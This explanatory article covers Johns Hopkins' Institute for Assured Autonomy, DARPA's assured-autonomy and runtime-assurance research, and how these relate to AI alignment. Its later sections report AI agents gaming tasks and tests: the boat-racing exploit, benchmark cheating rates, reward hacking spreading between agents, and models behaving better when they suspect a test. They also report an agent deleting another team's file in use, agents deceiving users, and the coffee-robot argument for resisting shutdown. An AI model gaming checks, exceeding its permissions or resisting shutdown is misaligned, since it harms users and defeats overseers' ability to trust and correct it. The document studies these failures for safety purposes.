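# Assured autonomy at Johns Hopkins and its relation to AI alignment research

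## The institute and the terms it uses

The Institute for Assured Autonomy (IAA) is a research institute at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, Maryland. It works on autonomous systems, such as delivery drones and self-driving cars, which make decisions with little or no human supervision. Assured autonomy is the engineering effort to build justified confidence that such systems will perform as expected, especially those that learn their behaviour from data. AI alignment is a separate line of research on a similar-sounding problem, how to make an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend. Researchers in both fields talk about safety, trust and intended behaviour, but they don't always mean the same things by those words.

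### Who runs it

The IAA is run jointly by the university's Whiting School of Engineering, in Baltimore, and its Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), in Laurel, Maryland. APL is a research division founded in 1942 as part of the American war effort. It is now a "university affiliated research center" sponsored by the Navy, which means that it maintains particular engineering skills for the Department of Defense under a long-term arrangement. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *About APL* (2025), these skills include combat systems and guided missiles, submarine security, and the test and evaluation of strategic systems. Federal agencies committed about $1.29 billion to research and development at APL in fiscal year 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers for research and experimental development*.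 The Defense Department supplied $834 million of that, a little under two thirds, and NASA supplied most of the rest.

Those figures describe the laboratory as a whole, whereas the institute's founding money came from inside the university. *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* (LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues, 2021) describes a $30 million investment from the president's office and names three civilian fields for future demonstrations: autonomous vehicles, safe cities and health care. The defence connection is easier to see in the requirements for the institute's executive director. The university's October 2020 job advertisement, *Executive Director, JHU Institute for Assured Autonomy Bloomberg Distinguished Professor* (Johns Hopkins University, 2020), required United States citizenship and eligibility for access to classified information, although the post was in the engineering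 school.

The usual founding date is 2020, the year of the $30 million commitment, part of which paid for a first round of ten research projects. The institute existed in some form before then. Donaldson's magazine profile, *Dr. Cara LaPointe*, says that LaPointe became co-director in January 2019 and mentions a partnership that year with AUVSI, the trade association for uncrewed systems. Anton Dahbura and John Forte, a former APL executive, developed the original vision, according to *Johns Hopkins Institute Works to Assure the Nation’s AI and Autonomous Systems*, an October 2020 press release from Johns Hopkins APL.

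Cara LaPointe and Dahbura were the first co-directors, one from each parent organisation. LaPointe, a former naval officer with a doctorate in mechanical and oceanographic engineering, managed a programme on assured intelligent systems at APL. Dahbura, a computer scientist, also headed the university's Information Security Institute. In 2021 the university appointed James Bellingham executive director above them. Bellingham had spent three decades developing small autonomous underwater vehicles. Johns Hopkins APL's *Marine Robotics Pioneer Bellingham to Lead Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* lists a post for him at each parent organisation, as a research professor of mechanical engineering and as a senior adviser in the APL sector that employed LaPointe.

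Bellingham was still executive director in March 2026, according to Johns Hopkins University's *How Are Marine Robots Shaping Our Future?* (2026), the notice for a public talk on his book. LaPointe has left the institute. After a period at the Department of the Navy, she became director of analysis at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, according to CSET's *Cara LaPointe*.

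### Three pillars and four qualities

The institute sorts its work into three "pillars". Technology covers research and engineering methods that make an individual system behave safely and acceptably. Ecosystem covers how the system interacts with its surroundings, including people, networks, older machines and other autonomous systems. Policy and governance covers the rules, which should develop alongside fast-changing technology, according to the 2020 job advertisement.

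LaPointe and colleagues argue that the pillars need joint study, because addressing each concern separately will miss the ways they interact. They say there is no "pixie dust" to sprinkle over a finished system to make it trustworthy. An engineer new to the subject might leave out the middle pillar. But a car that is safe on an empty road can still cause trouble among a thousand other automated cars, and LaPointe told Donaldson that considering each system's safety in isolation is not enough.

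The institute holds that an autonomous system should be safe and reliable, secure and resilient, seamlessly integrated, and ethical and beneficial. It places the first two of these four qualities under its technology pillar, the third under ecosystem, and the fourth under policy and governance.

LaPointe and colleagues illustrate the stakes with a story set in 2035. Overnight, a commercial drone leaves a locked box on the landing pad at a Baltimore policeman's front door. The box holds items his family might want to buy, based on their shopping history. He unlocks it with a scan of his face and retina and takes out a football with sensors in it. The drone is due back at midday for the empty box. In a second version of the story, the drone mistakes the window of the children's room for the porch and smashes through it, or it drops the box on the cat.

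Both mishaps are failures of the first quality, safety and reliability. In the story's accidents with other products, criminals buy the data from the policeman's "smart pills", and an automatic locking system shuts victims inside a railway station with a gunman. The drone alone can illustrate the remaining qualities, with some invented details.

Security can fail even when the drone's motors and navigation work faultlessly. LaPointe and colleagues mention attackers who make small, innocent-looking changes to a stop sign so that a car's recognition software misreads it. Someone could do the same to the markings on a landing pad and divert the parcel to another garden, or break into the company's servers and steal the family's face scans.

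A drone that flies well by itself can still fail at integration. A hundred drones from four companies might cross the same street at breakfast time with no way of giving way to one another or to a medical helicopter. Or the policeman might see the drone heading for the window and have no means of stopping it. The institute counts people's ability to understand what a system is doing, and to override it, as part of integration.

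The drone service could lack the fourth quality in two ways. The lock might recognise some customers' faces less reliably than others', so that certain families regularly can't open their own deliveries, or the company might leave poorer districts out of the service. In either case, the drone could land perfectly, resist every attack and share the airspace safely, and still fall short of the institute's standard, which includes benefit to all members of society, including the most marginalised.

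This is a rather broad idea of assurance. LaPointe and colleagues use "assured" and "trustworthy" as near-synonyms, and in an interview for Inside Unmanned Systems' *Five Good Questions*, LaPointe defined assured autonomy by listing the same four qualities. Engineers know roughly how to collect evidence about a collision rate, but it is much less clear what evidence would show that a drone service benefits society, or who should judge it. The institute's partial answer is that policy and governance can turn social norms and community priorities into requirements for the system. Assurance then depends heavily on whether those requirements are the right ones, as well as on whether the system meets them.

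### Assurance, verification and validation

Engineers use "assurance" in a narrower sense, to mean confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will perform as expected. It is not a guarantee. When Johns Hopkins APL described assured autonomy in a 2024 press release as a field that "ensures autonomous systems perform safely and effectively", it promised more than evidence can usually support. LaPointe is more careful and holds that no one can engineer all the risk out of such a system. The Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, likewise sought evidence that a system can satisfy explicitly stated functional and safety goals, in the wording of Shephard Media's *Assured Autonomy programme launched*.

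Autonomy is a matter of degree too. Lanier Watkins, a cybersecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins APL, suggested in an APL press release picturing it as a spectrum, with systems that need direct manual intervention at level one. A drone steered by a pilot over radio sits near that end. The drone in the story picks its own landing spot with nobody watching, so confidence in the landing has to rest much more on the machine.

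Verification and validation are central terms in this field, and people often confuse them. Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means showing that it meets its users' real needs, which the stated requirements may have missed.

Suppose a delivery drone's written requirements are to land within half a metre of an address's registered map coordinates, in winds of up to 30 kilometres an hour, and to set the parcel down undamaged. It meets them in all of a thousand test flights in those winds. At one customer's house, however, the registered coordinates fall in the middle of the driveway, and the drone sets the parcel down behind the rear wheels of the family car. The drone has passed verification, because it meets its written requirements, but it has failed validation, because meeting them did not result in the delivery the customer needed.

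More test flights against the same requirements would never reveal this, because each landing in the driveway would count as a success. Someone has to observe real deliveries or ask the customers, and then rewrite the requirement, perhaps to let each household choose its own landing spot. A drone can also break its requirement and still satisfy the family, for example by landing 80 centimetres off target, on the doormat where they wanted the parcel. The smashed window in the institute's story is probably a simpler fault that verification ought to catch, since any sensible set of requirements would rule out flying through the glass.

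In Donaldson's profile, LaPointe similarly wants a feedback loop between what people need to trust a system and the requirements engineers write for it. One of her examples is whether a system must be explainable, so that engineers can follow the reasoning behind its decisions. Some uses require this and others may not, but developers have to decide before they begin because the answer changes the design so much.

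United States government documents often group these activities under the acronym TEVV, which stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Testing means running the system and recording what happens, and evaluation means judging the results. The acronym is useful for naming a budget line or a department, but it can obscure which of the four someone has done, because a thorough programme of tests may include verification but no validation.

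### Where the evidence holds

Any evidence about a system comes from particular conditions. A system's operating domain is the range of conditions in which it is designed and approved to work. For the drone, this might be daylight, moderate wind, no snow, and houses with a marked landing pad. A buyer would learn very little about landing at night on a snow-covered pad from a thousand good landings inside that domain.

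The limit matters more when a system contains a learning-enabled component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data and not only from written rules. LaPointe explains that with ordinary software that behaves the same way each time, a tester can put the system into a given mode and check whether it does what it should. Engineers often can't predict the safe operating limits of a learned component, because there are rare cases that nobody knows about. A learned system may also work well up to a certain point and then fail badly, without the warning that a gradual decline would give.

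LaPointe gives the example of a vehicle that developers train in the Caribbean and then send to the Arctic. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. It can also occur within an approved operating domain if the training data covered part of that domain thinly. For example, the drone's makers might have approval for every suburb in Maryland but have trained its vision software almost entirely on houses with white porches.

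Since testing beforehand will miss some of these cases, LaPointe also wants tools that watch a system at work, which she calls monitors and governors. One such method, runtime assurance, monitors a system in operation and switches to a trusted backup when safety is threatened. If the drone comes within a set distance of an obstacle, its learned landing software might hand over control to a simple, well-understood routine that makes it climb and hover. Safety then depends on the monitor and the backup, so the protection fails if the distance sensor is wrong.

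A safety case gathers such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a claim, such as "the drone is safe enough to deliver small parcels to suburban houses in daylight." The claim breaks down into smaller ones: the drone will not hit people, it will land safely if a motor fails, and its operators will ground it in high wind. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as flight tests or an analysis of the motors, and a reason to think the evidence supports it. A critic can then point to a specific flaw, such as flight tests that never included children running across the lawn, or a hazard that none of the smaller claims covers. Because the main claim covers only that use, the same drone needs a new argument before it carries medicines to a hospital roof at night, even if much of the old evidence still applies.

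### Alignment and frontier AI safety

Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend. The word "try" makes this a matter of the system's aims rather than its skill, so a household robot that drops a plate while washing it is still aligned. A system that skilfully pursues something its users never wanted is misaligned, and greater skill makes the problem worse. Misalignment can arise through specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal objective in a way its designers did not intend. Alignment researchers also study systems that might resist correction, or behave well only while someone is checking. Much of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier AI safety is the wider effort to prevent serious harm from those models, whether through misalignment or misuse by people. Its best-known survey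 is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition, in February 2026, had more than 100 expert authors, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

*Making AI Safe and Fair*, from ISI, a computing institute at the University of Southern California, calls AI safety an emerging discipline whose scope "is yet to be defined". In *An ethicist’s take*, the philosopher Trumbull (2026) argues that the public debate over AI risk focuses too much on whether AI systems share human goals and too little on the methods a system may use to reach them. Trumbull wants companies and policymakers to decide in advance what an AI agent may not treat as a tool.

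## Assured autonomy in United States defence research

DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme in August 2017, before Johns Hopkins committed its $30 million to an institute of that name. Sandeep Neema, a computer scientist who worked at the agency from 2016 to 2022, conceived and managed it, according to a DARPA speaker biography. By May 2022 William Martin was leading the programme, according to *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office.

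### Why DARPA began the programme

Engineers traditionally assured a military vehicle by following strict safety standards while they built it and then testing the finished product for compliance. In DARPA's announcement of the programme (DARPA, 2017), Neema objected to relying on this approach because the standards mostly dealt with systems that had a human operator in the loop, and because existing methods assumed that a system stops learning once it enters service. If an aircraft's vision software retrains itself on last month's flights, any tests from before those flights were run on a slightly different version of the software.

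Another approach, which had gained attention with self-driving cars, was to find out how often human-driven vehicles crash and then run the autonomous ones long enough to show that they do no worse. DARPA objected that this could take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. For example, if human drivers have one serious crash per million trips, a tester who wants 95% confidence that the machine does no worse needs about three million trips in a row without a serious crash, and may have to start again after a major software update. Simulation is quicker, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about rare and catastrophic events, presumably because a simulator can only produce the elements that someone has built into it.

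Neema therefore preferred evidence tied to explicit safety goals. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already argued in a 2016 report that operators must be able to tell whether a deployed system is working reliably, and to act if it isn't. The programme also drew on formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that software meets its specification. These have a long record with conventional software but had made less difference to autonomous systems, because the surroundings are partly unknown and learned components can become too complex, as Topcu, Bliss and colleagues explain in *Assured Autonomy* (2020). Even for conventional software, DARPA was still pushing in February 2025 for wider military use of its formal methods tools, as Albon reports in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (2025).

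### Continual assurance

Neema's programme aimed at "continual assurance". DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines this as provisionally assuring a system's safety and correct functioning at design time, then monitoring, updating and evaluating that assurance in operation as the system and its environment change. An aircraft that taxis itself using a camera and a neural network can illustrate the steps.

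The work starts with a safety requirement precise enough for a computer to check, such as "stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline" or "never touch an obstacle". Engineers then analyse the learned component before anyone relies on it. They may be able to prove properties of a small network, or they may search a simulator for weather and lighting in which it fails. Either method gives them an operating domain for the network, but the assurance is provisional because the aircraft may leave that domain.

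Once the aircraft is in service, a monitor checks its speed and its distance from obstacles, and perhaps whether the camera's images still resemble the training images. When a check fails, a backup takes over, in this case probably just the brakes. Engineers then update the evidence by recording what set off the monitor, retraining the network or tightening its limits, and repeating the analysis on the new version. Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017) took the idea to mean that assurance could improve over time as a system learns. Assurance could also get worse if retraining makes the network lose an ability, so someone must be ready to withdraw approval.

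### When the backup takes over

The monitor and the backup together make up runtime assurance, which is older than the DARPA programme. The US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic system for avoiding ground collisions, Auto GCAS, in autumn 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same method can protect against an unreliable neural network controlling the aircraft.

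The difficulty is in deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking can now save it. They therefore define a "safe set", which contains only the states from which the vehicle can stay out of trouble for good. The learned controller may act only while the backup could still bring the system to safety. If $x$ is the present state, $F(x,u)$ is the state that follows from a command $u$, and $S$ is the safe set under the backup, the rule is:

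$$u_{\text{actual}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{learned}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{learned}}) \in S \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The monitor calculates where the learned controller's next command would take the vehicle, and allows the command only if the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from there. The proof of safety depends on the monitor, the backup and a model of how the vehicle moves. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to understand the network, and engineers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

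Suppose the taxiing aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second, its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second each second, and they take half a second to respond. Braking from speed $v$ at deceleration $a$ takes a distance of $v^2/2a$, which here is 12.5 metres. The aircraft covers another 2.5 metres during the delay, so it needs 15 metres to stop. Now suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and a parked truck is 15.3 metres ahead. By the monitor's next check, the truck would be only 14.8 metres away, so the monitor brakes now.

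This works if the monitor knows that the truck is there. Suppose instead that its sensor detects obstacles reliably only within 12 metres. By the time the truck registers, the aircraft needs 15 metres and has 12, and it will hit the truck at about 2.4 metres per second. The switching rule is still correct and the brakes are in perfect order, but the guarantee has failed. Engineers could fit a better sensor or limit the speed. The limit comes from setting the stopping distance equal to the detection range:

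$$\frac{v^2}{2} + 0.5v = 12$$

The limit is about 4.4 metres per second on a dry surface. If rain cuts the braking to 0.7 metres per second squared, the limit drops to about 3.8 metres per second.

A guarantee of this kind depends on its assumptions, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system departs significantly from it. Engineers can design for the worst plausible brake and sensor performance, but the aircraft then has to move more slowly or undergo more interventions. Some vehicles also lack an easy backup. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so its safe state might be a circling pattern clear of the ground.

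Intervening too often is itself dangerous. The requirements for Auto GCAS put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, leaving them unprotected. To find an acceptable setting, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The researchers concluded that an automatic recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

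### The first trials

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three trials from the programme's first phase, which followed 18 months of research.

Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and a company called SGT worked with Boeing on aircraft taxiing, using a flight simulator and a small test aircraft. Their toolkit, VerifAI, searches during design for conditions in which a learned system fails. They also built an "eyes-closed" safety method that detects abnormal input during operation and chooses a safe response. In the live exercise, the aircraft detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the researchers obscured the camera feed or added noise to it, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue.

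HRL Laboratories worked with Army engineers on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. The team used mathematical analysis to find situations in which an AI system might misbehave, then confirmed in simulation that these led to unsafe behaviour. On the real vehicle, learned software sorted laser-scanner readings into ground and everything else so the vehicle could avoid obstacles on a planned path. The team had proved some mathematical properties of this software. It had also built a monitor to measure how far the vehicle departed from the mathematical model, directly checking the assumptions behind the proof.

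The third trial used an undersea vehicle from Northrop Grumman, with teams from Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania. The vehicle inspected structures on the seafloor without a map of the area. It used much less time and energy than before and did in one mission what would usually have taken several. These results are mainly evidence of better performance, and it is less clear what they add about safety.

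These trials are evidence that the methods can work on real vehicles, but DARPA gave no failure rates or numbers of runs, so they don't show how often the methods work. Neema said important work remained before anyone could deploy the methods. The second phase was meant to make the tools more mature, scale them up, cover more hazards, make the tools robust to changes in the environment, and improve what a system does when something goes wrong.

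*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for taxiing aircraft. TaxiNet's neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A handwritten controller then steers. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because the simulated aircraft could start up to 8 metres away, the Berkeley researchers counted a run as a success if it came within 1.5 metres in ten seconds and stayed there until the 30-second run ended. Boeing didn't tell them which images it had used for training, so they had no hints about where to look for gaps.

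TaxiNet succeeded in 55% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9%. It did badly in the dim early morning and on bright, cloudless afternoons, and it veered off where another runway crossed its own. The afternoon failures were harder to explain. The team noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture after noon, and when they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the fault was in the network and not the steering.

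Retraining on a wider range of simulated conditions raised the success rate to 82%. Another version, trained with extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway, reached 86% and left the runway in only 0.5% of runs. But it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway, so the analysis has to start again after each change. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a simple prototype not meant for deployment.

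### Defence work by 2025 and 2026

These results are now several years old. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, credit the programme with advances in formal methods and runtime monitoring, but note that testers had no framework for comparing how thorough or effective the many new assurance techniques were. A Pentagon buyer could therefore have a lot of evidence about a vehicle but little idea of what was missing.

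The Air Force Research Laboratory has since applied runtime assurance to satellites. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) describe neural networks that learned to dock with other spacecraft and inspect them. A filter between the network and the thrusters enforces 14 constraints at once, including limits on separation, temperature and power. For most constraints, it makes the smallest change to a command that restores safety, which is less disruptive than switching to a backup. The team found that networks trained with the filter could come to depend on it, letting it take over in risky states, unless the training penalised each intervention.

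Working with Stanford researchers, the team also proved directly that a network in a simplified two-dimensional docking task would always dock eventually and never crash, wherever it started within a bounded region. The team considers this state of the art, but limited to the inputs and outputs of small networks and to fairly simple motion. The wider programme tested its methods in simulation and on laboratory drones that stood in for satellites, so evidence from orbit is still some way off.

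Neema's later programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), aimed to make the learned part easier to assure. DARPA (2022) launched it on the view that neural networks are hard to interpret, while systems that reason with explicit symbols and rules can be assured but handle real-world uncertainty badly. A neurosymbolic system combines the two. For example, a network might recognise a truck and a crossing, and written rules might then determine which vehicle gives way. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) set out three phases, beginning in gaming environments and ending with a fully autonomous surveillance mission in a live exercise. The budget rose from $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023 to $19 million in 2025, then fell to $4 million in 2026. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) attributes the fall to a budget realignment and, probably,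 to the programme nearing completion.

DARPA has continued in this direction with CLARA, which it expected to start on 22 June 2026 (DARPA, 2026). According to DARPA's *CLARA*, companies usually tack reasoning tools onto a large language model or similar system, which gives weak assurance. The programme aims to integrate learning and reasoning much more tightly. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability to humans, based on logical proofs and vetted building blocks. This definition does not include monitoring in operation, which was central to the 2017 idea.

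AI control of military aircraft has moved well beyond taxiing. In July 2026 DARPA announced that an AI agent had flown a modified F-16 from the operational fleet in Florida (Smith, 2026, *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*). By September, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and DARPA was preparing for combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. In the F-16 flights, a test pilot stayed in the cockpit and could take back control with a switch. This is a sensible way to run a test, but it relies on a human operator as the backup, as Neema said the old standards did, and an aircraft with nobody on board will need a different one.

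Newer vehicles may also contain foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind systems such as chatbots. Verifying one of these directly is much harder than verifying a small docking network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), an academic research agenda, proposes keeping such models away from direct control. A model would turn camera images into explicit descriptions of objects and their positions, with a measure of uncertainty, and could answer "unknown". Other software, which engineers can analyse, would reason from those descriptions, and a monitor and verified backup would still guard the vehicle. The descriptions can be wrong, and the agenda lists their accuracy among the open problems. The runtime switch doesn't remove that problem, for the same reason that good brakes didn't help the taxiing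 aircraft with the 12-metre sensor.

### Links with Johns Hopkins

Ashley Llorens of APL helped organise three workshops on assured autonomy funded by the National Science Foundation, the first two in October 2019 and February 2020. LaPointe represented the institute at all three, and Dahbura also represented it at the second. In the resulting report, Topcu and colleagues call assurance "context-dependent and not once-and-for-all", so engineers should verify a design provisionally and keep rechecking the assumptions. This is very similar to DARPA's continual assurance.

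In other respects the workshop report is closer to the institute's three pillars. It covers ethics, privacy, regulation, education and the effects of autonomy on work, and it recommends a network of research institutes. It also describes a circular problem that better engineering can't fully solve: developers can't deploy autonomous systems widely without assurance, but can't complete the assurance without wide deployment. Topcu and colleagues suggest that regulators could help by allowing calculated risks.

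APL has a more direct role in the defence work. DARPA selected it to test and evaluate the technologies that the other ANSR teams developed, and to demonstrate their value for military missions. The institute, which APL helps to run, does not have this role. The DARPA programme's Assured Autonomy Tools Portal has also carried a call for papers for the International Conference on Assured Autonomy, a series connected with the institute. The institute has university funding and civilian plans, and these contacts don't make it an offshoot of the DARPA programme.

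## How assurance and alignment differ, and where they meet

### A draft report and two communities

In about 2021, I-Jeng Wang and Aryeh Englander tried to cover assurance and alignment in a single survey for the institute, the *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*. It was meant to run from algorithms to ethics and regulation, but they wrote only an overview and a chapter on specification problems, and left the rest as headings. No final version seems to have appeared. The draft is not the institute's official position, for which the article by LaPointe and colleagues is a better guide.

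Englander, an applied mathematician at APL, has also done doctoral research on risk analysis, particularly existential risks from very advanced AI. That background probably explains why the draft takes alignment so seriously.

The draft describes how engineers traditionally make a system safe. They work with experts to anticipate almost everything that could go wrong, then verify and test the design. If a problem remains, they restrict where people may use the system. Wang and Englander call this kind of test, evaluation, verification, and validation (TEVV) inadequate for many modern AI systems because nobody can foresee enough of the failures. A city street is less predictable than a runway, and no one fully understands a large neural network. They still consider safety engineering extremely valuable, but think it needs significant revision.

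Englander's chapter then discusses problems that assurance engineers rarely address. One is the learned optimiser, a trained system that runs its own search for ways to reach some goal. Training rewards results, so this inner goal may differ from the one the designers intended. Another is a system that deceives its operators about its aims or resists their corrections. The 2021 draft treated deception as a problem for very advanced AI. By 2026 the catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. These cases show that such behaviour already occurs, but not how common it is.

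Francis Rhys Ward had described the split between the fields a year earlier in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). Ward had worked on York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme and was about to begin a doctorate on safe AI. One community, in which Ward placed the Johns Hopkins institute, sets safety requirements for present and near-term systems and gathers evidence that the systems meet them. The other studies the consequences of AI that might match or exceed human intelligence, and how to make machines pursue what people want. Its standard example is a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't do this if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries.

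Both groups call their subject "AI safety". DARPA's *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* credits the programme with establishing a community of AI safety researchers, although the programme worked on problems such as taxiing aircraft. Ward thought each side could learn from the other and cited a talk in which Englander argued the same.

### Specifying the right behaviour

An assurance engineer usually starts from a written requirement, such as Boeing's 1.5-metre limit for the taxiing aircraft. Alignment researchers tend to start from the worry that nobody can write down everything they want. Englander's chapter gives the example of a boat-racing game in which researchers rewarded a learning agent for its score, assuming a high score meant winning. The game also gave points for hitting certain markers, so the agent circled in one place, hitting them repeatedly, and never finished the race.

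This is specification gaming. It is also a failure of validation, like that of the drone that leaves parcels behind the family car. The drone came across the gap in its requirements by accident, at one house, but the agent's training was a search for the highest score, so it was likely to find any gap. Rewriting the requirement after each discovery works less well when the next system will search harder.

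Some researchers therefore try to have the system infer what people want. In imitation learning, the system copies human demonstrations, but people can't demonstrate every situation and the system generally can't outperform them. In reward learning, the system infers what objective would explain people's choices, and can then pursue that objective in ways nobody demonstrated. As Wang and Englander point out, these methods typically assume that people know their true objective and act on it, which is doubtful. For example, a system that watched someone snooze an alarm every morning might infer that they like being late.

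Specification gaming is still common in some of the newest models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

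In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A rule against deleting files in use would have covered this, but someone has to think of each such rule.

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%), so small differences between models mean little. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. Still, the difference between 1% and 60% is far too large to be noise, and it counts against the most pessimistic view. Some developers have evidently made cheating rare on scenarios they didn't write and Gray Swan keeps private.

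### Bounding the operating domain

When an engineer can't fix a fault, a good alternative is to keep the system away from the conditions that cause it. If an automated taxiing system for aircraft fails at dawn, an airline can forbid its use at that hour. Restricting a general-purpose agent this way is harder, because people buy it to handle whatever comes up. The difference is one of degree, since a self-driving car in a busy city also meets situations that nobody listed in advance.

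The behaviour of other agents is a particularly difficult part of the domain. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked on tasks with an automated check and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

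A tester who had examined one of these agents alone would have had good evidence about the wrong operating domain. Adding a condition such as "no cheating in the shared record" would not be enough, because the operator would also have to control what an agent had seen before. Vaid moved agents to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Wiping an agent's memory between tasks might solve this but make the agent less useful.

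### Recognising a test

Boeing's taxiing network performed badly in afternoon shadows whether or not anyone was checking. Most assurance evidence relies on the assumption that a system will behave in use as it did in the test if the physical conditions are alike.

Ordinary engineering has exceptions. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, but people had written the software to do that. A frontier model can learn to recognise a test during training without anyone intending it.

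A model that suspects a test won't necessarily behave differently because of it, but the possibility weakens the evidence from good behaviour. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and cheats 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, the testers will see a cheating rate of 1%:

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 10\% = 1\%$$

If the model never suspects a test in real use, it cheats there at ten times the rate measured in testing. A second model that cheats 1% of the time everywhere would produce the same test result. More tests of the same kind would measure the 1% more precisely but would not distinguish the two models.

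Engineers would ordinarily respond by making the test more realistic. That should help, but a capable model may notice details that the testers missed. This is a kind of distribution shift in which the relevant difference between test and use is what the system believes about its situation. Assurance methods developed for vehicles have no standard way to measure that, so good test results can't replace oversight in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls such oversight ever more critical because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

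### The dispute over reliability engineering

Some alignment researchers conclude that conventional engineering has little to offer them. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed, and on Twitter in 2021 called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022, Achiam wanted people to write a specification for advanced AI, with hundreds of pages of required behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for different uses.

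Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replies from the alignment side. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can match a highly capable person at almost any intellectual work. Byrnes spent about six years as a physicist at an engineering firm whose other staff built missile guidance systems and part of a probe that flew into the sun's corona. The argument runs roughly as follows:

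1. High-reliability engineering requires people to know exactly what a system should do in every situation they care about.
2. Much of an AGI's economic value would come from work such as founding and running an innovative company on its own.
3. Nobody can specify that work in advance, because it consists largely of finding things to do that nobody has thought of.
4. So engineers can't make an AGI safe by writing a detailed specification of its actions and building it to match.

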